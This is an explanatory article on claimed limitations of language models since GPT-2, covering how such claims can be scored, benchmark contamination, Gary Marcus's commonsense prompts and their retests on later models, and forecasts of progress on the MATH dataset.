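# Claimed limitations of language models since GPT-2 and how they have fared

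## What a claimed limitation says and how it can be scored

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since OpenAI released GPT-2, an early and much-discussed example, in 2019, researchers and critics have published many claims about what such models cannot do, such as add large numbers, count the letters in a word, reason about causes, combine familiar parts in a new way, or reverse a relation they have learned. Some of these claims were out of date within a few years, and others still hold. Sorting them requires some knowledge of how the models work and close attention to what each claim asserted, because "GPT-3 cannot do this" and "no language model will ever do this" are easy to confuse but need very different evidence.

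### How a language model arrives at an answer

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the quantity that training reduces as the model's surprise at the true continuation. If the model gave that continuation probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

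A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks often several letters or digits long. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the model receives each one as a number. It receives the word "strawberry" as a few of these numbers rather than as letters, which Barolo gives as the reason models miscounted the r's for a long time. Such a failure may come from the form of the input rather than from weak reasoning, and a bigger network with the same vocabulary gets the same input.

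Scale means the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights; GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. Researchers have found fairly regular "scaling laws": average prediction improves as all three quantities grow. But nobody can use these laws to work out the size at which a model will start to manage a particular skill, such as multiplying four-digit numbers.

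Language models have also changed in ways other than size since 2019. A model runs its text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, so an immediate answer, given with no written reasoning and no tools, uses very little computation. If the model first writes intermediate steps (written reasoning, also called chain of thought), each token of those steps gets its own pass through the layers, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. At first researchers got models to write these steps by showing them a few worked examples. Since OpenAI's o1 (2024), developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write them unprompted. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the kinds of writing that ended in correct answers.

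In tool use, the model writes a request that names a function and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model continues from. When a model multiplies this way, a calculator does the multiplication, and the model only has to request it when needed and copy the numbers correctly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) traces the dismissal of these systems as "just autocomplete" to a confusion between the training objective and the deployed system, tools included. The same confusion can also make a model look more capable than it is. A chatbot's correct twelve-digit product is evidence about the deployed system, but perhaps not about the model alone.

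Most released models have also gone through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Among other things, fine-tuning teaches them to follow instructions instead of continuing the text. A comparison between GPT-3 and a 2026 model therefore mixes at least four changes, only one of which is scale.

### Three strengths of claim

Take multiplication again. A critic who has watched a model fail at it might write any of these sentences:

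1. This model gets most products of two four-digit numbers wrong.
2. Larger models of the same kind will go on getting them wrong.
3. No model of this kind can multiply four-digit numbers.

Suppose that a larger model comes out two years later and multiplies almost without error. The first sentence is still true, because it reported what one model did, and only a rerun on that same model could overturn it. The second sentence was a forecast, and it has failed if the new model is of the same kind and worked under the same conditions. If the new model called a calculator, the forecast stands. The third sentence ruled out success for a whole class of models, so a single success by any member of the class refutes it. A thousand failures would make the impossibility more plausible, but only a proof could establish it.

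Published claims of the two stronger sorts are easy to find. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) forecast that larger versions of the models of the day would not solve the dataset's competition problems in the foreseeable future if trends continued. Browning and LeCun made a claim of impossibility in their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, arguing that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they added that this would hold "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, has not softened his position since. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that human-like intelligence needs a different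 approach.

Claims about understanding are hard to score because it is often unclear which test result would count against them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and a world outside it, but points out that it then implies little about behaviour. On that definition, a translation program that had built a rich internal model of the world from text could consult it for every sentence and translate superbly, yet still operate without meaning. No score could refute such a claim. It becomes testable only when someone ties it to a specific task, and the test then scores performance on that task.

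Bowman's main complaint is that researchers slip from the weakest claim to the stronger ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could fool the best reading-comprehension systems by adding text to the test passages. One system's score fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems", which turned an observation about old programs into something close to a law. Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) repeats the warning with an example that counts against Bowman himself. It finds that a 2018 claim of human parity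 in machine translation, which he had called severely overstated, was much more reasonable by 2025.

### Four verdicts and a 90% mark

A claim with a task attached can receive one of four verdicts. The right-hand column of the table shows what each verdict would mean for the claim that language models cannot multiply two four-digit numbers in an immediate answer. "Fresh items" are new questions of the same kind as those in the original test, written so that the model cannot have seen them.

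| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved | Leading models answer at least 90% of fresh items correctly, at the difficulty and under the conditions named in the claim | 94 of 100 new products right, with no working and no tools |
| Partly dissolved | Leading models reach 90% only with aids that the claim excluded, or only up to a certain length or size | 94 right with written working; or 94 right, but only for three-digit numbers |
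| Persisting | Leading models still miss the 90% mark under the claim's own conditions | 60 right |
| Undecided | Scores are high, but controls do not show that they measure the ability in question | 94 right, on products that may have stood in the training text |

A claim that fits both middle rows counts as partly dissolved, unless the original report of the failure already acknowledged the easier success.

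The 90% mark was chosen for this reference and doesn't follow from any theory. Even careful people would fail a 100% mark, because they make mistakes and test questions contain errors. A 50% mark would count a skill as present in a model too unreliable to use for it. At 99%, some dissolved claims would move back a row. The test also needs enough questions to make a lucky pass unlikely. A model that is right 80% of the time will get at least nine out of ten questions right in about 38% of trials, but at least 90 out of a hundred in less than 1%.

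How the questions are chosen matters just as much. Some researchers build tests by having people write questions until a given model fails, and keep only the questions it gets wrong. Bowman observes that this model will then score zero however able it is, as long as it makes any mistakes, and that similar models will also do badly. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up only of questions where they disagreed with the majority. A low score on such a test is therefore not enough to rate a limitation as "persisting", because the questions have to represent the task as the claim described it.

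### When the clock starts and stops

A limitation's duration is the time from the first published claim to the release of the first model shown to meet the mark. Only released models count, since outsiders cannot check unreleased ones.

The first model shown to pass a test may not be the first that could have passed it. If nobody retests a claim from January 2020 until 2024, when a model released in March 2023 passes, the interval is 38 months. A model from 2021 might also have passed had anyone tried it, so this is an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower.

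Late retests are common. Bowman notes that researchers deliberately repeat successes from one generation of models to the next but tend not to repeat failures. He also drew ten papers at random from a 2021 conference's analyses of pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and half examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The typical gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. An analysis that late could miss large improvements. On one small set of commonsense puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have run with much the same code, got 96%. A claim that still holds has no end date, only an age so far, which complicates any average of how long claims last.

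### Contamination

A new model's correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that a claimed limitation has been overcome, because the question has usually been on the internet for years, often with the right answer beside it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or of patterns peculiar to the test, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer that its predecessor had to work out. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that the limitation remains, because the model failed despite any help from its training data.

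*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test material gets into training data: copied test files, blog posts and worked solutions, fine-tuning sets that imitate the test, and developers who add test items on purpose to raise a score. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new tests are soon contaminated too, because people copy them into forums and code repositories. Larger models also memorise more of their training data word for word, so when scores on an old test rise with model size, the cause could be greater ability or just more memorisation.

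When the blogger Scott Alexander tested a later model on the psychologist Gary Marcus's GPT-2 prompts in 2022, he paired each with a similar one of his own to make sure that OpenAI had not inserted the answers by hand, as he explains in *My Bet*. One extra question per prompt guards against that trick but is far too few to establish a 90% success rate.

Even a large set of fresh items can include tasks that a model has already seen in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded versions of test questions. One problem in MBPP, a test of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does this. They found at least one reworded version of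 every MBPP question and of about 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers filter their data mostly by looking for matching strings of text, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded versions.

The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On a related test of detective puzzles it stayed at about 28%, but that is close to guessing, so it is only weak evidence that nothing carried over. Training on reworded logic puzzles, by contrast, barely helped or did harm. Training on reworded programming problems also raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real gain in skill. When the fine-tuning data contained as much duplication as the team estimated to be natural, three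 small models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. Nobody outside the leading companies can run the same check on those companies' models, because their training data is secret.

Testing a model on new items rules out memorised answers, but not practice on the pattern. Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the claim was that models cannot multiply, a model that learned to multiply from a million examples is a counterexample. If the claim used a puzzle as a sign of general reasoning, success after practice on that type of puzzle is weak evidence, and the model should also do well on a control, a differently built test of the same ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such a control beside every headline score. They grant that a model trained on every common task might be just as useful in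 practice, however shallowly it generalises. A claim about general ability is scored "undecided" if no control exists.

The evidence on particular limitations starts with hand-picked prompts, bets and numerical forecasts, followed by tests that researchers have repeated on successive released models. Some claims are also addressed by controlled experiments, in which researchers decide what a model can learn, and by mathematical proofs about what the underlying network can compute.

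## Hand-picked prompts that broke GPT-2 and GPT-3, tried again on later models

Much of the early evidence against language models came from people who typed the start of a sentence and looked at how the model finished it. Some of the best-known examples are Gary Marcus's. His essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient in January 2020, presented GPT-2 as a test of an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that intelligence grows from built-in structure, such as a grammar or a notion of physical objects. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke think that nearly all of it comes from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of space, time or objects, and learned only from 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. If it could reason anyway, the empiricist view would gain considerable support.

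### Trophies, cookies and lost keys

Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote fluently, kept to a topic and handled typing errors well. He then tested whether it could keep track of simple situations. It gave "five trophies" as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies as the total for four plates with one cookie on each. Scott Alexander, who quotes most of the prompts in *My Bet*, gives two more examples. In one, someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 gave the keys' location as "a little tower in England". In the other, a water bottle breaks and the water runs out, and GPT-2 wrote that a few drops of beer remained.

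GPT-2 named the right language for major cities but usually failed on smaller places. After "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it wrote "Greek", and it was also right for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five smaller places, and it gave a sensible language only for Figueres in Spain. For Mykonos it answered Creole, and for Hamburg, English. Its answers also changed from one run to the next. When told that a man was from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, it gave his likely language as Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic.

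The essay gives one overall score, about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. From all this he concluded that current systems "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality", and that GPT-2 was "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

The examples amply support the claim that GPT-2 could not do these things. But the advice about investment also assumes that bigger models of the same kind would keep failing, and results from one model of one size cannot show a trend. Marcus also argued from principle that predicting that a number will follow the words "the total number is" is different from working out how many trophies are on the table. But a system trained hard enough on the first task might learn to do the second because it improves prediction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's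 co-founder, had made a similar point to *The New Yorker*, saying that perfect prediction would be equivalent to understanding.

### 157 tests of GPT-3

GPT-3 came out later in 2020, and Marcus tested it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had it, ran their prompts that August. They used a few of the failures in an article for *MIT Technology Review* and put the complete results online. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests. Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or just barely possible.

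The two men call these totals, which work out to a score of 45%, "essentially meaningless" and discourage anyone from using the collection to measure progress, with good reason. They wrote the prompts to be hard for the language software of the day. They tried each one on *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw out those that the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. The 157 tests also include reruns of prompts with typing errors. And most prompts count twice, because Summers-Stay ran them at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the token it rates most probable, while at his preferred setting it draws from among the likely ones. Nine prompts ran only at temperature zero and 74 ran at both settings, which makes 83 prompts in all, including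 near-duplicates.

A version of GPT-3 had already failed every prompt that survived the screening, yet GPT-3 then got 45% of the tests right. The game may have run a weaker version or added text of its own, but chance clearly played a part too, since results at the two temperature settings often differed. In one prompt, a dinner table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature zero, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half with a table saw. At the other setting, it said the table would have to be taken apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another prompt, a party guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette and regrets it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which is a reasonable answer. At the other setting, it changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

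The sawn door and the cremation association that *MIT Technology Review*'s readers saw were real outputs, and they illustrate the authors' point that GPT-3 was unreliable. They don't show that GPT-3 was unable to produce the right answers, because it had produced them under the other setting.

Some of the marking was also strict. When GPT-3 had a diner without a spoon ask a neighbour to share one, Marcus and Davis marked it as a failure, reasoning that nobody does this in a restaurant. Another judge might have accepted it. Open-ended continuations have no answer key, so a more lenient tester could later report progress where there had been none.

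### The retests of 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Alexander tried many of the same prompts on OpenAI's latest model, which he describes in *My Bet* as an advanced version of GPT-3. He had a bet with a reader about image generators, and he used the prompts to argue that such flaws tend to disappear within a year or two.

Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. The new model correctly counted three trophies and four cookies, named the right languages for people from Mykonos and Hamburg, and wrote that drinking hydrochloric acid would probably kill you. It still got the location of the keys wrong, now placing them in a purse, and wrote that the broken bottle still held a third of a litre of water. Alexander was unsure about two more answers, including one in which a person from Trenton, New Jersey, again spoke fluent Spanish, so he counted "between five and seven" successes out of nine.

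In the Trenton case, the prompt's wording may have caused the failure, which is a problem for the whole method. Hardly anyone from New Jersey announces in English that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a plausible continuation, and the model went on to describe a proud Latina. When Alexander instead asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model wrote "English". It also placed the keys on the table in the bar once he asked a plain question. Some of GPT-2's failures may have had the same cause, but we cannot tell how many, because Alexander rephrased the prompts only for the newer model.

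He then tried six prompts from the article about GPT-3 and awarded 4.5 points:

| Prompt, in brief | GPT-3, August 2020 | Newer model, June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| You add grape juice to cranberry juice and are thirsty | You drink it and die | You take a sip to check the taste | Right |
| The dinner table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
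| A lawyer's suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean | He wears the bathing suit to court | He wears it, with a long apology | Half |
| Janet wants to buy Jack a top, but he has one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | Wrong |
| You left your clothes at the dry cleaner's; where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | A cremation association | The ash makes the drink bitter | Right |

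Two of his four clear gains, the table and the lemonade, are prompts that the original GPT-3 had answered acceptably at its other setting. The improvement still stands, but the six prompts are weaker evidence of it. In his reply to Alexander, Marcus passed on Davis's more general point that retesting only the old failures can reveal gains but not losses.

Suppose a model gets each of a hundred prompts right half the time, purely by chance. A critic runs them once and publishes the fifty or so that failed. If someone reruns those fifty on the same model, about 25 will come out right, so the score appears to rise from zero to 50% although the model hasn't changed. About 25 of the unpublished successes would now fail, but nobody reruns them. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions on the newer model, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had. The newer model gave fewer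 absurd answers and got some new questions right, but it did worse on others.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen prompts and judged every answer correct. The reader first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts briefly, which will have removed some of the ambiguity that misled earlier models. A model with a true success rate of 80% would get all fifteen right about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would do so about 20% of the time. A rate much below 80% is therefore unlikely, but fifteen correct answers are too few to establish that GPT-4 met the 90% mark.

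The prompts had been online for up to three years, and some people suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Training on Marcus's pages would not have helped much, since they mostly show the wrong continuation under each prompt, though somebody at OpenAI could have written better answers. The reader reworded a couple of the prompts and saw no drop in performance. As with Alexander's paired examples, this makes deliberate patching less likely but doesn't rule it out.

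If one accepts GPT-4 as the first model shown to handle the whole set, the intervals are 38 months for the GPT-2 prompts (January 2020 to March 2023) and 31 months for the GPT-3 prompts (August 2020 to March 2023). For the counting problem, the interval would be 41 months, because Marcus had already raised it on Twitter in October 2019. These are upper bounds. The individual prompts that the 2022 model got right were solved after at most 29 months for the GPT-2 set and 22 months for the GPT-3 set.

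The retests don't show whether the later model did better because it was larger or because it was trained differently. Alexander subtitled his post *AI Size Solves Flubs* and called the 2022 model bigger. Marcus identifies it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. A model trained to treat a prompt as a request will do better on prompts written as disguised questions, whatever its size.

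### LeCun's object on a table

Marcus's early critics included Yann LeCun, who in 2019 dismissed the trophy problem as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained GPT-2 to handle. In a January 2022 podcast interview, however, LeCun claimed that even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said this is obvious to people, but "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this".

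GPT-4, released fourteen months later, correctly answers that the object normally moves with the table. LeCun had claimed this was impossible, so one correct answer is enough to refute the claim. GPT-4 can take in images as well as text, and LeCun was speaking of text alone. But in June 2022 the text model in Alexander's retest had already worked out that a table too wide for a doorway could go through without its legs, which is no simpler a physics problem.

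LeCun may well have been right that few writers had spelled out what happens to things on a moving table, but he was wrong to conclude that a language model couldn't learn it from text. People often write about events that depend on it, such as drinks spilling when someone bumps the table or plates being carried in on a trolley. A model that must predict such passages can pick up the regularity without ever reading it as a stated rule. This one example does not settle his wider argument, that text contains only a tiny part of what there is to know about the physical world and that machines will have to learn the rest from something like video. Settling that would take a broad test of physical knowledge.

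### Marcus's reply and Alexander's answer

Marcus replied to Alexander within days in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepts that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but is not sure that InstructGPT improved on GPT-3. He also admits that, without proper access, he and Davis had been "playing 20 questions" and could only develop a good hunch. But he denies that the examples were ever the point. He and Davis had sorted the failures into six classes (biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs), and in his view no model had solved any of them. He argues that the newer models had only been trained on more text, that they still lacked what he calls cognitive models of the world, and that anyone who tried could still break them.

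Researchers had just found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, which makes the model write out its reasoning, raised GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. The method failed the first time Davis tried it, on a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. The model wrote that someone must first bury the cow, that a new cow then takes nine months to be born, and that Sally's cow would therefore be alive again in nine months.

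Marcus ended by offering to test GPT-4 with Davis. He said that if they had unrestricted access, and if the model was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples of failures" within a day, including in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turned down the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. Since they agreed on the likely outcome, the bet would have tested little. If two people try 300 prompts in a day on a model that gets 95% of them right, they will find about fifteen failures, enough for an article, and the model will still have passed the 90% mark. A model can be both easy to break and usually right, which is why critics and enthusiasts often talked past each other over the following years.

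Alexander's main objection was that the failures did not support Marcus's conclusion. He guessed that a human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights, an estimate he called "irresponsible". By that estimate, GPT-2 was roughly 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was roughly 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He did not think this proved that a brain-sized model would reason as well as a person, and he was close to 50-50 on the underlying theory, but he could not see how it showed the opposite. He argued that if one model solves 20% of all reasoning problems and the next solves 40%, a critic who expects progress to stop short of 100% should explain where and why.

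Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old he knew. She got 73% and GPT-3 got 63%, which would be about 11 and 9.5 right answers out of fifteen. He argued that nobody concludes from four wrong answers that a child has no model of the world, so the same kind of mistake cannot prove that a program has none. The comparison rests on one child, but the logic holds as far as it goes, because a wrong answer can come from a missing ability or an unreliable one, and you can't tell which from the answer alone. Likewise, GPT-4's fifteen right answers do not prove that it has a world model.

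Marcus's position is stronger as a claim about rates. If language models stay weak at practical reasoning, then successive models should score low on a few hundred new practical reasoning questions, written without first checking which ones the current model fails. Researchers can test that claim. Alexander came close to denying it when he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. Neither man's collection of prompts could settle the question, because both chose their prompts because models had failed on them.

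### Newer trick questions

In early 2025 Marcus published another set of failures. He asked ChatGPT for a table of all the US states with population, area and median income, and it left some out. It also made mistakes when he asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, released in May 2024. One of his critics put similar requests to o1, a reasoning model then available for $20 a month, and got all fifty states and none of the errors Marcus had reported, although the critic asked about vowels in US states instead of provinces. Marcus had made the mistake Bowman warned of four years earlier, presenting a result about an older model as a result about the technology. Counting vowels, like counting the r's in "strawberry", is also a poor test of understanding for a system that reads tokens instead of letters.

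Altered easy puzzles are a better test of what Marcus was claiming. In 2025 people changed details in famous riddles so that they were no longer puzzles. In one original riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son"; the surgeon is his mother. In the altered version, the surgeon is explicitly identified as the boy's father, and the question is still who the surgeon is. Quite capable models still answered that the surgeon was his mother, and sometimes added a short explanation of gender stereotypes. Other models were asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that held both. They had him cross back and forth, as he must in the original puzzle, which also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

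These failures are also hand-picked, but each can be compared with the original puzzle. The model solves the original, and the altered version is easier, so difficulty can't explain the error. The most likely explanation is that the original appeared so often in its training data that the familiar wording outweighs the changed detail. Contamination, which normally raises scores, lowers them here. This directly supports Marcus's picture of a program that relies on remembered word sequences, at least when a question closely resembles a famous one. It doesn't show that the program can do nothing else, and people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

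The "car wash" question, which spread on social media in February 2026, asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash very close by. Several widely used chatbots recommended walking, citing the short distance, the exercise and the fuel saved, and overlooked that the car has to be there. Other models got it right, and some gave different answers on different tries. The question doesn't rely on a famous riddle. It tests practical reasoning, like Marcus and Davis's 2020 example of the lawyer in his bathing suit.

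The prediction that people would keep finding failures in that class has held for nearly four years since Marcus repeated it, through several generations of models. The kind of failure seems to have changed. GPT-2 lost count of three trophies in a plain sentence with no misleading cue. The questions that models got wrong in 2025 and 2026 mostly contain a strong cue for the wrong answer, such as a well-known riddle or a short distance paired with a choice between walking and driving. Marcus had allowed for something like this when he wrote that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs instead of one, though the car wash question is only a couple of sentences long.

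A viral question is a very poor guide to how often such failures occur. If people ask a model a million everyday questions and it gets 99.9% of them right, it will still make a thousand mistakes, and the funniest will be shared most. Once a question is famous, later models may also have trained on it, which spoils it as a test. To find out whether a model has the underlying ability, one would have to ask about other errands where something has to be brought along, such as taking a bicycle with a flat tyre to a nearby repair shop or a dog to the vet. Some questions should look similar but have the opposite answer. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift voucher at the car wash can walk, and a model that has merely learned to answer "drive" whenever it reads "car wash" will get that wrong.

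## Bets and numerical forecasts made in advance

People who test new models on prompts that older models failed choose which prompts to use, when to run them and how to grade the answers, usually with some idea of how the new models perform. A forecast with a set date and a rule for deciding the result removes most of that freedom, because it fixes the questions before anyone has built the model being tested and stays on the record if it is wrong.

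A forecast needs a precise rule for judging whether it came true. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that she was clearly wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*).

### The extrapolation to 10³⁵ weights

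Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH dataset in March 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with an answer that a program can check. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who did not like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

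Size seemed to help very little. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion weights, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. The team assumed that accuracy would go on rising by the same amount each time the number of weights grew tenfold, and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce the figure:

- Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights is a 15-fold increase, or log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18 factors of ten. Each factor of ten therefore added 1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.28 percentage points.
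- Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or 33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 factors of ten.
- 1.5 × 10⁹ weights multiplied by 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵ weights.

The whole calculation depends on a gain of 1.5 points. With a gain of 2.5 points, the same method would have given about 10²⁵ weights. Nobody could build a model of either size, so the team concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms from the wider research community.

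In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, one of the creators of the MATH dataset, paid for forecasts of the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They expected 12.7% in 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast the score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

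The timing of the result exaggerates the forecasters' error. Google published the 50.3% score on the day the forecast came due. If it had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Steinhardt's later checkpoints are therefore valuable, because the score on a single date can be badly misleading when progress comes in jumps.

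### What Google changed

The result came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from PaLM, Google's general language model, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They put four worked examples before each problem so that Minerva, which had no calculator, wrote out a solution before its answer. They also sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually few ways to get it right.

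| Weights | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The middle row is the strongest evidence against the extrapolation. A model with 62 billion weights passed 40%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had calculated that this would take a model about a million billion billion times larger.

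Yet their line was roughly right about the effect of size alone. Extended to 540 billion weights, it predicts about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before the mathematical training. The match is partly luck, since the GPT-2 models had been trained on MATH problems and PaLM had not, and PaLM's own scores rise more steeply with size. But even a straight line through the scores of PaLM's smallest and largest versions reaches 40% only at about 10¹⁹ weights. The mathematical training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%, and voting added nearly 17 points. Size still mattered after that training. The largest Minerva scored more than twice as high as the smallest on single solutions, although it was trained on much less of the mathematical text.

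There were hints of this in the 2021 results. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, given extra training on exercises and solutions, did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that lacked this training. But when the largest GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because one early mistake spoiled the rest of the solution. The team suggested that written solutions might help once models made fewer such mistakes.

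Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger copies of the same models would not be enough, but they overestimated how hard the missing part would be to find. They expected it to take conceptual breakthroughs, whereas Google used more mathematical text, a better prompt and majority voting. The Hypermind forecasters foresaw the ability but missed the date by three years.

After that the forecasts improved. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, and the score a year later, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). That score came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), closed on 1 January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%. That score passed the 90% mark at most 46 months after the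 original claim, under a rule against calculators. The problems had been public all that time, so contamination may have raised the score.

### Foxes, lipstick and a three-year bet

Scott Alexander's bet, which led to his retest of Marcus's prompts, was about image generators. These are not strictly language models, but they have to interpret written requests, and Vitor, the commenter who took the other side, saw the same weakness in both. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 would draw all the requested objects but combine them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that truly solving this was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general human-level intelligence. Alexander predicted in *My Bet* that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise basically the same, that would solve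 all these problems.

They agreed on five prompts in June 2022. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Each also named a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one image that was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes.

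These terms favored the machine. A generator that gets one image in five right has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and so about a 99% chance of passing at least three prompts. It could therefore win the bet while falling far short of the 90% reliability threshold used here.

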